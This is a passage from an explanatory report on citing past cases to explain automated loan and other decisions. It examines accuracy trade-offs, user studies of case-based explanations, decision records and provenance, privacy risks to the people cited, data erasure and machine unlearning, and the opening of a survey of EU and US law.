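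An interpretable model need not be traceable to past cases. The Explainable Boosting Machine uses curves to explain a refusal and does not identify any past borrowers. The nearest-neighbour rule is the only one of the fully transparent models that does identify them, and it performed much worse. As Su and colleagues point out, Rudin and co-authors themselves listed modern case-based methods among the field's "grand challenges" in 2022. So the evidence supports Rudin more strongly on interpretability in general than on the kind of traceability that produces a list of past borrowers.

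### Undecided cases and computing time

Average accuracy leaves out the cases that a system declines to decide. The loan precedents determined the outcome for only 53 of 104 possible applicants, and AOC performed well only when it discarded candidate actions far from its records. A system that answers only when it has good examples looks more accurate because it leaves the difficult cases to somebody else.

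Suppose a model that cites past borrowers decides 80% of loan applications and gets 95% of those right, while loan officers decide the rest and get 75% right. Together they are right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91% of the time. A black box that decided every application and was right 92% of the time would be slightly more accurate than this combined process, even though 92% is lower than the first model's 95%. A fair comparison includes the officers' mistakes as well as their wages.

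The undecided applicants are people who resemble few past borrowers, perhaps because the lender rarely accepted anyone like them. They would wait longer and get a decision that isn't based on a past case, so a system that is very traceable on average may be least traceable for them.

Traceability can also add computing time, which matters more when there are many decisions to make. On the June 2026 leaderboard, the tuned version of TabDPT took about 287 seconds per 1,000 predictions, compared with 2.6 for LightGBM, even though TabDPT ran on a graphics processor and LightGBM on an ordinary one. TabDPT's time works out to less than a third of a second per applicant, which hardly matters for a mortgage but would matter for checking every card payment as it happens.

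Testing a model like TabDPT takes more computation than using it. *Beyond IID* did not run TabDPT on tables of more than 100,000 rows, because cross-validation on a table with a million rows would have taken eight million passes through the model. A lender with a very large database might have enough computing power to make daily decisions with such a model but not to test them thoroughly.

### The same accuracy for different people

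Two models that each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants may disagree about none of them, if they make the same mistakes, or about as many as 200, if their mistakes never coincide. A lender that replaces a black box with an equally accurate model that cites past examples may therefore refuse many people the old model would have approved, and approve others it would have refused.

An unchanged average is little comfort to those people. The kind of mistake can also change. The wrappers on DeBERTa missed more toxic statements and flagged fewer harmless ones. In lending, a similar shift would mean more bad loans and fewer good applicants turned away, which only some lenders would welcome. Accuracy can't show this shift because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

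Disagreement between models can also be useful. If two models are equally accurate and only one refuses N, the data do not clearly support the refusal, and an officer could review the file. To detect such disagreements, the lender has to keep running the second model after choosing the first.

### Accuracy against biased labels

All these comparisons depend on the recorded answers being right. In the toxicity data, people rated each statement from 1 to 5, and Su and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as toxic. An accuracy of 81% therefore means agreement with those raters at that cut-off. A wrapper's answer that differs from theirs could be a mistake or a better judgement of what is toxic.

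When the labels are past decisions, their errors can be systematic. Suppose loan officers decided 1,000 applications correctly except for 50 good applicants, whom they refused because of where they lived. A black box that copied the officers perfectly would score 100%. A model that decided every case correctly would score 95%, because it would approve the 50 people the officers wrongly refused. Switching from the black box to this model would therefore look like a five-point loss of accuracy.

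Outcome data can be unreliable too. The COMPAS comparison uses new arrests as its outcome, and these depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Loan repayment is a more accurate record, but a lender has it only for the applicants it accepted.

A citing model trained on the officers' decisions might refuse an applicant by citing similar applicants whom the officers had wrongly turned away. Someone who read those files might notice the pattern, but each repeated injustice would count as a correct answer in the accuracy score. To find out how much accuracy it would really lose, a lender could ask independent reviewers to decide the cases on which its two models disagree, without telling them what either model or the officers had decided. Cases where the models agree don't affect the comparison, because both models are right or both are wrong.

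## What people do with examples as explanations

A lender that gives up some accuracy to be able to cite past borrowers presumably expects someone to use the citations. N might use them to decide whether to appeal, a loan officer to decide whether to follow the software, and an auditor to look for unfair refusals. Microsoft advises designers to show users similar examples, and lists trust, understanding and help with troubleshooting among the benefits. It also warns that users may find the criteria for similarity meaningless.

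Examples can improve trust, understanding or decision accuracy without improving all three. Trust is a willingness to accept or rely on an output. Understanding is knowing how the system works or what it would do in another case, and decision accuracy is how often the final decision is right. For example, a letter about C could make N trust a wrong refusal without helping N understand it.

### Judging the fairness of a refusal

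*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) compared four ways of explaining an unfavourable automated decision. A case-based explanation described the most similar past customer. For instance, an insurer denied a driver called Sarah its cheapest price and told her about Claire, a similar driver who had an accident the following year. The other three explanations described how much each fact counted (input influence), what would have to change to reverse the decision (sensitivity), and how often people of the same age, gender or income got each outcome (demographic).

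In an online experiment, 325 people in Britain read twelve fictional cases about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts. Each person saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. Apart from some differences in the loan cases, the style had no significant effect on whether people thought the process fair, the factors appropriate or the outcome deserved.

Another 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each with a different style of explanation. They rated case-based explanations lower than sensitivity explanations on whether the process was fair and the factors were appropriate, and in the loan cases they also thought the outcome was less deserved. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and focus on the facts of the case. N would normally get one letter, so the larger experiment is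 closer to N's situation, though someone who applies to several lenders might compare their explanations.

Interviews with 19 more people give some idea of what bothered them. One said that an earlier employee's poor performance didn't mean the next one would perform badly. Another called a refused applicant a victim of a system that had to generalise from someone else. Both complaints apply equally to a model that learns from the same people without citing them as examples.

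In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested the same four styles on a real model they had trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. They divided 160 crowd workers in the United States into eight groups of only about 20 people, one for each combination of explanation style and training data. Each person rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. The case-based explanation usually gave the number of past defendants whose recorded facts were identical to the current defendant's, and the percentage of them who had the predicted outcome.

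Case-based explanations got lower fairness ratings than input influence (p = 0.06) and demographic explanations (p = 0.08), but only after the analysis controlled for participants' existing views on machine learning and the use of race. Neither difference meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Dodge and colleagues still conclude that people generally see case-based explanations as less fair, but these figures are weak evidence for that.

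A low rating may also be the right response. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, little more than half of whom reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the model predicted. An explanation that makes people doubt those predictions is useful, even if it lowers their opinion of the software.

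Both experiments measured opinions about other people's cases. Neither tested whether an explanation helps someone find a mistake or write a better appeal, which is the help N would need to contest the refusal. A direct test would plant errors in some of the decisions and count how many people found them. Evidence from people with something at stake is also scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the British justice system affected the people whose own cases went through them.

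### When fewer people appeal

Researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The study tested explanations in general, not explanations based on past cases. According to UCD Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale when people had an explanation, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

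Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 when people were told how the AI worked and 4.33 when they were told how it reached the result. All three are above the midpoint of 4. Trust rose with an explanation, and the researchers attribute 61% to 72% of that relationship to people feeling respected.

Whether fewer appeals are good for accountability depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer corrects every mistake that someone appeals.

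| Explanation | Appeals | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals that stand | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| Discourages everyone equally | 300 | 30 | 70 | 10% |
| Helps people recognise mistakes | 300 | 80 | 20 | 27% |

The second and third explanations reduce appeals by the same amount, but the second leaves 50 more wrong refusals in place. The Dublin figures can't be used to distinguish these situations, because they measure what people intended to do after one imagined ruling. A lender could learn more from how often appeals against its refusals succeed, provided it also had someone review a random sample of uncontested refusals.

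An appeal can have value even if the decision was right. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes an appeal's use in correcting errors from its value in respecting the litigant's dignity. In Bovens's terms, an appeal also puts the decision before a forum that can question it. A loan applicant who understands a correct refusal and decides not to spend months fighting it has lost little, but one who gives up because the letter sounded respectful may have lost the only chance to make the lender answer for the decision.

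In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed if the AI judge held a hearing or gave more interpretable decisions. A hearing, unlike a more interpretable decision, also gives the litigant a chance to reply.

Examples could discourage an appeal or help someone make one. A letter that cites only C makes the refusal look sensible, but a letter that also cited E, who repaid, would give N a case to cite in an appeal. The lender chooses which letter to send, and the one that produces more trust may be less useful to N.

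### Professionals and wrong advice

A doctor or loan officer needs to accept the software's good advice and reject its bad advice. Examples are most often recommended for such users, and one small study found a large gain in accuracy. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), Barnett, Guo and colleagues built a prototype network that sorts recordings of brain activity into six types, including seizures. It compares each new recording with 45 stored ones.

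Eight medical staff, including a nurse, a technician and several doctors, classified the same 100 recordings with and without the system, two weeks apart. None was an expert in reading such recordings. Their average accuracy was 47% without the system and 71% with it, and all eight improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

However, the gain can't be credited to the examples, because the screen showed a comparable past recording next to a bar chart of the model's predictions, and no group saw the chart alone. Someone who ignored the past recording and copied the tallest bar might have improved just as much. One user praised the probabilities, while another thought the system was worst at finding comparable recordings. The test also used 100 recordings on which experts largely agreed, although the system was designed partly for ambiguous cases.

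All seven users who answered a survey thought they had become better at recognising the patterns after the stage with AI. The three users who had that stage first averaged 49% when they later worked alone, compared with 46% for the five who had not yet used the system. With so few people, this difference is not evidence that the first group had learned anything.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments comparing kinds of explanation, in which people without expertise classified cases from either tables or text with a model's help. Examples of the nearest past cases were the only explanations that improved their performance. Highlighting the inputs that mattered most did not. The examples helped even though neither model, a random forest and a simple classifier based on word counts, made its predictions by looking up those cases.

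*Position* (Dodge, 2022) quotes a less encouraging result from Van der Waa and colleagues. Both examples and rules seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved performance over no explanation. The two sets of results may differ because of the task, the users or how the researchers chose the examples. They don't support a general claim that examples make professionals' decisions better or worse.

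Newer experiments on other kinds of explanation suggest that it is easier to make people accept an AI's advice than to help them tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people switched to the AI's answer after first giving a different one. Those with no experience of AI who saw text explanations switched in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where the AI was wrong.

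Citations are perhaps the closest thing to past cases in this research, since they also point to something outside the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the model's answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

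If citations caused those changes, they would add 43 correct answers per hundred cases of the first kind and remove 57 per hundred of the second. They would help overall only if the first kind were at least a third more common than the second. The comparison groups the model's answers by whether they had a supporting citation, so other differences between the answers may explain part of the effect. A doctor could well react the same way to a named earlier patient, but that would need a separate test.

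Expertise seems to offer some protection against wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which experienced physicians resisted such advice better than lay people did. The paper also notes that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

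Examples that disagree, like the mixed citations in Sun and colleagues' oxygen test, might do better because they give the user a reason to doubt the advice. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same advice, some of it wrong, with no examples, only supporting examples, or examples on both sides. They would need to measure separately how often doctors accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice, since overall accuracy can rise just because most of the advice was good.

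### Auditing many decisions

An auditor can search thousands of decisions for a pattern that no single applicant would see. Dodge and colleagues' experiment is also relevant, although its participants were crowd workers. In 23 test cases, changing only the recorded race reversed the prediction. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than others, and the gap was wider with the two explanation styles that cover an individual case than with the two that describe the whole model. The evidence was stronger for sensitivity explanations (p = 0.02 against input influence) than for case-based ones (p = 0.07).

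Readers of a sensitivity explanation learn directly that a defendant of another race would have got a different result. A case-based explanation shows them that only about half of the matching defendants had the predicted outcome, which reveals that the case is borderline but not what role race played. It could hardly have revealed that role in this experiment, because race was one of the facts used for matching and the software compared defendants only with identical defendants of the same race. An auditor looking for discrimination should instead retrieve people who match on everything except race.

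Examples are better suited to checking whether the data support a prediction. An auditor could run the matching on every case and list those where most identical people had the opposite outcome. That would be about 170 files to examine, or 16% of the 1,056 people in the test data. Participants who saw individual or demographic cases were also nearly the only ones to question the training data.

An auditor needs to decide what counts as fair before looking at any of this. About a third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime. They rated the model trained on the original, racially biased data no less fair than one trained on data adjusted to reduce the bias. Asking that group whether a decision felt fair would not have revealed the bias.

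### Dodge's case against examples

Dodge, who led that experiment, has since argued that case-based explanation is a bad idea unless the model uses nearest neighbours or something similar. He makes four objections in his paper.

One objection to explaining decisions with examples is that users seem to dislike it. Dodge relies on the two fairness experiments and van der Waa's study, and adds that a survey of 1,102 papers found fewer than five with adequate user tests. But the fairness results are weak or depend on people comparing several styles of explanation, and van der Waa's criticism applies to rules as well as examples. The shortage of user tests is a reason to run more of them. Someone may also dislike an explanation because it exposes a poor decision.

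Dodge's next objection is that "similar" has no fixed meaning. A difference of one thousand in income can change the decision for someone near the lender's cut-off, while a difference of ten thousand can't for someone far above it. Facts missing from the data make this worse, because two borrowers who look alike in the table may have quite different jobs or debts. Dodge accepts that missing facts probably harm every style of explanation, but thinks they harm examples most. The reply is that a named case helps people ask about the missing facts. If N is told about C, N can ask whether C had a steady job, which N would not think to ask if told only "your income is below 28".

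He also argues that examples are too weak as evidence for the claims they are used to support. If the model didn't compute its decision from the examples, they can even contradict it. For instance, the software may predict that someone will reoffend when most identical people did not. Dodge compares examples to the reason the bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly gave for robbing banks, which was that the money was there. That reason is a fact about banks and doesn't explain why Sutton wanted the money.

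This is his best argument against examples that someone finds after the decision. It is much weaker against a computation link, and Dodge grants that examples are sound for nearest-neighbour models. He could reply that few people use such models, since they made up at most 3.3% of entries in a 2021 survey of data scientists. No explanation can prove that N will default, because the prediction is only a probability. If N receives a contradictory example, it is an excellent ground for appeal.

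Finally, a lender can use examples only if it has access to the training data and is allowed to show it. Even without names, a combination of details may identify a past borrower. This limits where a lender can use examples, but it doesn't show that they explain decisions badly. A hospital could sometimes avoid the problem by citing a small library of cases that patients had agreed to share, though the matches would be worse for unusual patients.

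Dodge prefers explanations that describe where the decision would change, such as "you would have got the loan with an income of 28". N can act on that sentence more easily than on C's file. But it doesn't justify the cut-off, while the five past loans would let N ask why the lender put it there. Both explanations are useful to an applicant who wants to challenge the rule as well as satisfy it.

### Who gets the blame

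An explanation can also affect whom people hold responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that explanations produced after a decision can make people blame the developers less. People assign blame partly based on an agent's reasons for acting. Software that appears to give reasons may therefore seem to have intentions, or at least to have been able to act otherwise, and so may seem to deserve blame itself.

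Blame may also fall on the person who received the decision. An explanation such as "earn two thousand more and you will qualify" suggests that the applicant controls the result, even if they have no way to earn more. Developers decide what the explanation contains, so they could deliberately encourage either impression, or offer explanations as a substitute for regulation. Lima and colleagues recommend asking before development starts whether a system needs such explanations, preferring models built to be interpretable, and testing explanations on the people who will receive them. They also want binding rules instead of self-regulation.

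Lima and colleagues describe a shift of blame towards the applicant. Their argument draws on research about blame and about how people see machines, and user studies support parts of it. In Binns and colleagues' interviews, some participants found a refusal fairer when the applicant could have done something differently. One approved of a lender that refused a loan but named the extra income needed. Another said that drivers with many accidents deserved their higher premiums unless they had just been unlucky. These responses show the shift, but they are a few remarks about fictional people.

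Evidence that people blame the software is more mixed. One interviewee called the computer rude, but another said you couldn't really judge a computer that only did what it was told. The Dublin researchers interpret an explanation as a signal of respect from the court, which suggests that participants still saw an institution behind the AI. Participants' lower intention to appeal would protect whoever made a mistake, but the reported figures don't show whom participants blamed.

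Examples probably put less blame on the applicant than sensitivity explanations do, because N can't change what C did. The interviewee who spoke of a victim of somebody else's record was not blaming the applicant. Dodge and colleagues suggest that explanations based on data may instead direct attention to problems in the data and away from the algorithm. That could help an auditor find a biased record. It could also let the lender present C's default as the cause of the refusal and obscure the fact that people chose which files to use and how to measure similarity.

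Choosing an interpretable model would not necessarily prevent this. Lima and colleagues criticize explanations added afterwards, but the sentence "you resemble a past defaulter" reads the same in a letter whether the model computed its answer from C or a separate program found C later. The lender could reduce the risk by also naming, in that letter, the manager who approved the comparison and can overrule it.

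## Keeping records of past cases and protecting the people in them

A letter that names C and the responsible manager helps N only if the lender can later show that the comparison took place as described. N may appeal a year after the refusal. By then the lender may have added borrowers, changed the scale or replaced the model, so repeating the comparison with the current software and data may give a different answer.

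### What a decision record contains

Suppose the lender refused N under the three-neighbour rule, with income divided by ten. It averaged the outcomes of D, E and C and got 0.33. The lender needs every item in this table to repeat that calculation.

| Item | N's record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | income 26, two missed payments | N now earns 30, which would make E, D and B the nearest three, and the rule would approve |
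| Model version | three nearest cases, equal weights | a newer version uses five cases and would approve |
| Training-set version | files A to E | the lender has since added H, who matched N exactly and repaid, so the rule would approve |
| Processing code | divides income by ten | on the original scale, the rule would still refuse N but would cite C, D and B |
| Random seeds | none needed for this rule | a model whose training involves chance could come out differently |
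| Threshold | approve above 0.5 | nobody could tell whether 0.33 meant refusal |
| Human override | the officer's name, action and reason | nobody could tell whether the officer followed the software |

Losing the processing code may cause the damage that is hardest to notice. The rerun gives the right decision but replaces E, the borrower N would most want to mention in an appeal, with B. The lender should also store the estimate, the cited cases and their weights on the day of the decision, so it can check the rerun against them.

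A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The lender's estimate, which moved halfway towards each outcome in turn, finished at 0.61 with the files in the order A, B, C, D, E, but would have finished at 0.23 in the order A, B, E, C, D.

The record of each decision can give a version number for the training data instead of including a full copy, as long as the lender logs every change to the files and can rebuild old versions. The lender can also store a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the data that almost certainly changes if the data change. The fingerprint can be used to check that a restored copy is the right one, but not to recover lost data.

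Even a complete technical record can leave out the cause of a bad decision. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where people don't think to record how their organisation works. They add that an incomplete record can lead people to look for a problem in the wrong place. If a manager had told officers never to overrule the software, and nobody wrote that down, N's refusal would seem to result from a fault in the data.

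### Data that passes through several companies

The record of N's two missed payments may have reached the lender through other companies. Suppose a phone company wrongly reported one of them to a credit bureau, which passed it on. With only one missed payment, N's nearest three would be B, D and E, and the rule would approve the loan. The lender's own record would still show two missed payments and a correct calculation.

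*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes extending the record to cover everything that feeds into a decision and everything that follows from it, including which company handled the data at each point. An investigator could then trace N's refusal back to the phone company, and the lender could find every other decision that relied on the phone company's mistake. The same records would show whether C's "defaulted" came from the lender's own accounts or from a debt collector.

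The records can also prevent mistakes. Singh and colleagues suggest rules that stop a model from using data that are past an expiry date or come from an unreliable source.

There are two main ways to capture provenance. Programmers can write code that logs chosen events, but this misses any events they didn't think to include. The operating system or platform can instead record all data passing between programs, which misses less but can produce enormous, complicated logs. Neither method captures an officer's reasons unless the officer writes them down, so Singh and colleagues expect most systems to need a combination of methods.

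Keeping these records is harder across companies than within one. Each company would probably keep its own part of the record, and an investigator would need to combine them. A common format helps, and the web standards body W3C already has one, called PROV. But a company has a reason to leave things out of a log that could be used to prove it liable, although the same log might also clear it. *Decision Provenance* sets out a research agenda and does not test a working system, but it argues that organisations could benefit straight away from keeping such records internally.

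The logs may themselves be sensitive. A record of N's refusal contains N's finances and points to three borrowers, two of whom defaulted.

### Explanations that expose past borrowers

Suppose C's neighbour knows that C earns 26 thousand and has missed three payments. The neighbour applies for a loan with those figures, and the nearest-case rule returns C's row, which is marked "defaulted".

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested a similar attack on explanations that show the training examples with the most influence on a prediction. They submitted each training record as a new case and checked whether the explanation included that record. In a second attack, they started with none of the training data and tried to recover it. They searched for queries on which the records already recovered had no influence, so that the explanation had to show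 others.

| Data | Training records | Own record shown, top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Recovered by the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 2,000 | 33% | 63% | 75% | 4.0% |
| Adults' incomes | 2,000 | 10% | 21% | 28% | 4.6% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 16% | 24% | 28% | 99.4% |

The second attack can recover only about as many records as the data has columns. The photograph data had 2,048 columns, more than the number of photographs, while the other two sets had just over a hundred. All the models were simple, and the training sets were small. With more data, the share of people whose own record appeared fell slowly, but the number of such people rose.

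Unusual people were often at greater risk. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital data, or about four in each training set, and top-five explanations revealed all of them. But being in a minority did not always increase the risk. Only 1% of people under 20 in the income data were revealed, probably because almost none of them had a high income, so the model could easily predict their income level. Unusual records with high influence scores may also be the easiest for an acquaintance to recognise.

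An explanation that describes an imaginary person can still expose a real person's data. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in counterfactuals, which describe someone similar to the applicant who would have got a different result. One method it tests picks a suitable person from the training data. Another, NICE, copies values from a real person into the applicant's record until the decision changes. On the COMPAS data, each NICE counterfactual exactly matched three training records on average. On credit data with 23 columns, NICE counterfactuals almost never matched any. Two methods that adjust the applicant's own figures produced almost no matches on any of the four datasets.

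They then used a collection of counterfactuals and a small sample of similar people to try to work out who was in the training data, without access to the model. The attack worked mainly on COMPAS, the smallest of the four datasets, where it ranked a random training member above a random outsider between 60% and 69% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time, and on the other three datasets the attack did so between 49% and 53% of the time.

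These averages don't show that a person in an explanation is safe, because anyone whose full record appeared in a counterfactual is exposed. On one of the income datasets, the method that picks real people scored only 0.51, perhaps because most of the people tested had never appeared in one.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that such attacks usually matter. Several people may share the facts an attacker knows, so a match doesn't prove that a particular person is in the data unless the data cover the whole population, in which case everyone's membership is already known. The paper makes an exception for data on a sensitive subject, such as patients in addiction treatment. This is a good reason not to treat every successful guess as a breach. The argument is weaker when an explanation displays the record, because the attacker can read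 the outcome and a row with hundreds of columns will rarely fit two people. An uncertain match can also do harm, since C's neighbour could start a rumour without being sure.

Withholding the records and publishing only their scores may not protect the people in them. *Curation Leaks* (2026) shows that scores used to select valuable training data can reveal who was in the data, and attribution methods such as TRAK can supply those scores. N's file needs as much protection as C's, because an explanation can also expose the new applicant. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attack studies, describes an attack by Luo and colleagues that used a customer's explanation report to reconstruct the customer's private data. The report listed the weight of each input and showed no past cases.

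### Ways to protect the people cited

| Measure | What N might see | What it protects | What the explanation loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | someone who earned 20 to 30 thousand, missed at least two payments and defaulted | C's identity, if enough people fit | details that might distinguish C from N |
| Group summary | one of the three most similar borrowers repaid | individual rows, unless the group is small or uniform | any particular case to dispute |
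| Synthetic stand-in | an invented borrower similar to C | C's identity, if the copy isn't too close | a real outcome that N could check |
| Differential privacy | a decision from a model trained with added noise | everyone in the training data, up to a set limit | individual past cases |
| Disclosure to an auditor or court | the auditor's or court's findings | C's privacy from N and the public | N's own chance to examine the case |

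Masking is safer when more people fit each description. One method groups similar records so that each description covers at least k people. *Multi-Objective Optimization-Based Anonymization of Structured Data for Machine Learning Application* (2025) applied grouping to German credit records. Before grouping, between 698 and 959 people could be linked to other data, depending on the threshold. With few groups, the number fell to zero in several settings, but dividing the records into more groups increased the risk again.

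A broad description can make an explanation wrong as well as vague. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found that requiring each counterfactual profile to cover at least two people usually protected sensitive facts better, but left far fewer valid counterfactuals. Masking also fails to protect privacy if everyone in a group had the same outcome. In the table, only C and D fit the masked description, and both defaulted. If the lender released both masked rows, C's neighbour would learn that C had defaulted, even without knowing which row was C's.

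Summarising other people's data in explanations goes back at least to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Privacy-Preserving Pervasive Systems* (2017), which called for explanations that could not be traced to a single user. But a summary of only three people gives them little protection. Anyone who knows that D defaulted and E repaid can work out from "one of the three repaid" that C defaulted.

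Synthetic substitutes suit medical images because masking may destroy the part a doctor needs to see. *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement* (2023) separates the features of a chest X-ray that identify the patient from those that show disease, then replaces the identifying features with an invented identity. Earlier methods had trouble preserving the medical content and making the images realistic. A doctor can compare signs of disease using a synthetic image but can't use it to look up what happened to the patient. The hospital would need to keep a protected link to the original for anyone who had to check it.

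Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee by adding carefully measured randomness. In its basic form, any result must satisfy

Pr(result with C in the data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(same result without C)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1 and the lender refuses N with probability 60% when C is in the data, it must still refuse N with probability at least 54% when C is not.

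This rules out citing C. A letter containing C's row has some chance of being sent if C is in the data and none if C isn't, and no value of ε makes a positive number less than or equal to zero. The guarantee also limits how much any one person can change a decision so, by design, it weakens the influence that attribution methods look for. Oksuz and colleagues note that an explanation computed only from a differentially private model keeps the guarantee for the training data. The guarantee no longer holds if the explanation also draws on the original files. Private training also doesn't protect N's own application.

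Less formal protections, such as added noise, sometimes work. In one study in the review, clipping, masking and adding noise reduced leaks about who was in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. In another, altering the explanations had little effect on an attack that copies the model, changing its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Both studies used images, so the figures may not apply to a lender that shows past borrowers' files.

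Only disclosure to an auditor or court keeps the full case available as evidence. The EU's highest court also requires this approach when a company objects that an explanation would reveal other people's data or trade secrets. Oksuz and colleagues list access control as a proposal that no study in their set had tested against attacks, and access control can't stop an authorised reader from passing a file on. The lender could send N a masked version of C's case and let an auditor compare it with the original.

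### When a cited person asks for erasure

Suppose C asks the lender to delete C's data, as people in the EU can under the General Data Protection Regulation. This right has exceptions, such as for data needed in a legal claim. If no exception applies, the effect of the deletion on N's case depends on the model.

Under the three-neighbour rule, deleting C's row also removes its effect, so the next applicant with N's figures gets the loan. The lender can no longer repeat the calculation that led it to refuse N.

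The cut-off rule has the opposite problem. Deleting C's file leaves the cut-off at 28, although without C the lender would have set it at 26 and approved N. Until it retrains, the lender will keep refusing people with incomes of 26 or 27 because of a record that nobody can examine. A prototype network can have the same problem. If a hospital deletes the scan behind a prototype, the prototype's coordinates still affect diagnoses, but doctors can't see what they represent.

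The lender could keep a reduced entry recording that one erased case, with the outcome "defaulted", supplied a third of the weight in N's estimate. People could then still check the sum, but N could not dispute the facts about C. If the lender can connect the entry to C, it hasn't fully erased C's data.

Other copies may exist at the credit bureau, in backups and in the index that finds similar cases. Singh and colleagues suggest using provenance records as an inventory of where personal data has gone, which would help the lender find these copies. But the lender can't delete C's details from a letter that N has already received.

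Erasure requests can also bias the remaining data, since people who defaulted may have more reason to make them. If C and D both had their records erased, only borrowers who repaid would remain, and a model trained on those records would have no examples of default.

### Retraining and unlearning

The surest way to remove C's effect is to retrain the model, and any network that supplies its coordinates, without C. N would then qualify under the cut-off rule and could reasonably ask for a new decision, although C's request for privacy is not evidence that N will repay.

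Retraining a large model after every request would take a lot of computing. The lender could reduce this by dividing the data into, say, ten parts, training a separate model on each, and averaging their predictions. Removing C would then mean retraining only one of the ten models. This helps less if requests arrive together. If 20 requests are spread at random, each part has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of containing none of the 20 people, so the lender would have to retrain about nine of the ten models. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which may make it less accurate.

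Machine unlearning means removing an example's effect from a trained model, often without full retraining. An approximate version uses the influence-function formula to estimate how the parameters would differ without the example, then changes them by that amount. When the lender gave everyone the same estimate, the formula captured four-fifths of the effect of removing D, so this kind of unlearning would leave a fifth of that effect in the model.

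Retraining tests by Li and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues showed that the estimates can be much further off for neural networks. An unlearning method based on the same estimates would have the same errors, although these tests did not examine unlearning itself.

Another approach trains the finished model to do worse on the unwanted examples, much as Liu and colleagues did with the comparisons behind a language model's bad answers. This may suppress a particular answer but still leave the model different from one that had never been trained on those examples. If the model became unusually bad at predicting C's record, that could show that somebody had tried to remove it.

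To check whether unlearning worked, the lender can compare the result with a model retrained without C. Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining for every request, but the lender could do this for a sample. A check that takes less computation is to attack the model and see whether C still appears to be in the training data. If the attack fails, that proves little, since the attacks by Babaei and colleagues often did no better than chance on people who definitely were in the data. Oksuz and colleagues also point out that averages hide especially vulnerable people, such as those with unusual records. So the lender would need to test C's own record, using an attack that detected C in the original model.

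## What the law requires a decision-maker to explain

None of the main European or American rules on automated lending gives N a right to see C's file. They require the lender to give reasons, describe its procedure or keep records, which it can usually do without identifying a past borrower. In Europe, the relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and a directive on consumer credit. American lenders follow Regulation B, which implements a law against discrimination in lending. The OECD's principle on traceability is not legally binding.

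| Rule | Factors | Procedure | Counterfactual | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | which of N's data the lender used | how it used them | one possible way to explain | no |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18 | no | the logic and risks of the automated assessment | no | no |
| AI Act, Article 10 | no | no | no | where training data came from and how people prepared them |
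| AI Act, Article 12 | no | no | no | automatic logs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | main elements of the decision | the system's role | no | no |
| Regulation B | principal reasons | no | no | the application file |
| OECD principle | no | no | no | datasets, processes and decisions |

### When the GDPR requires an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the lender must at least let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the refusal.

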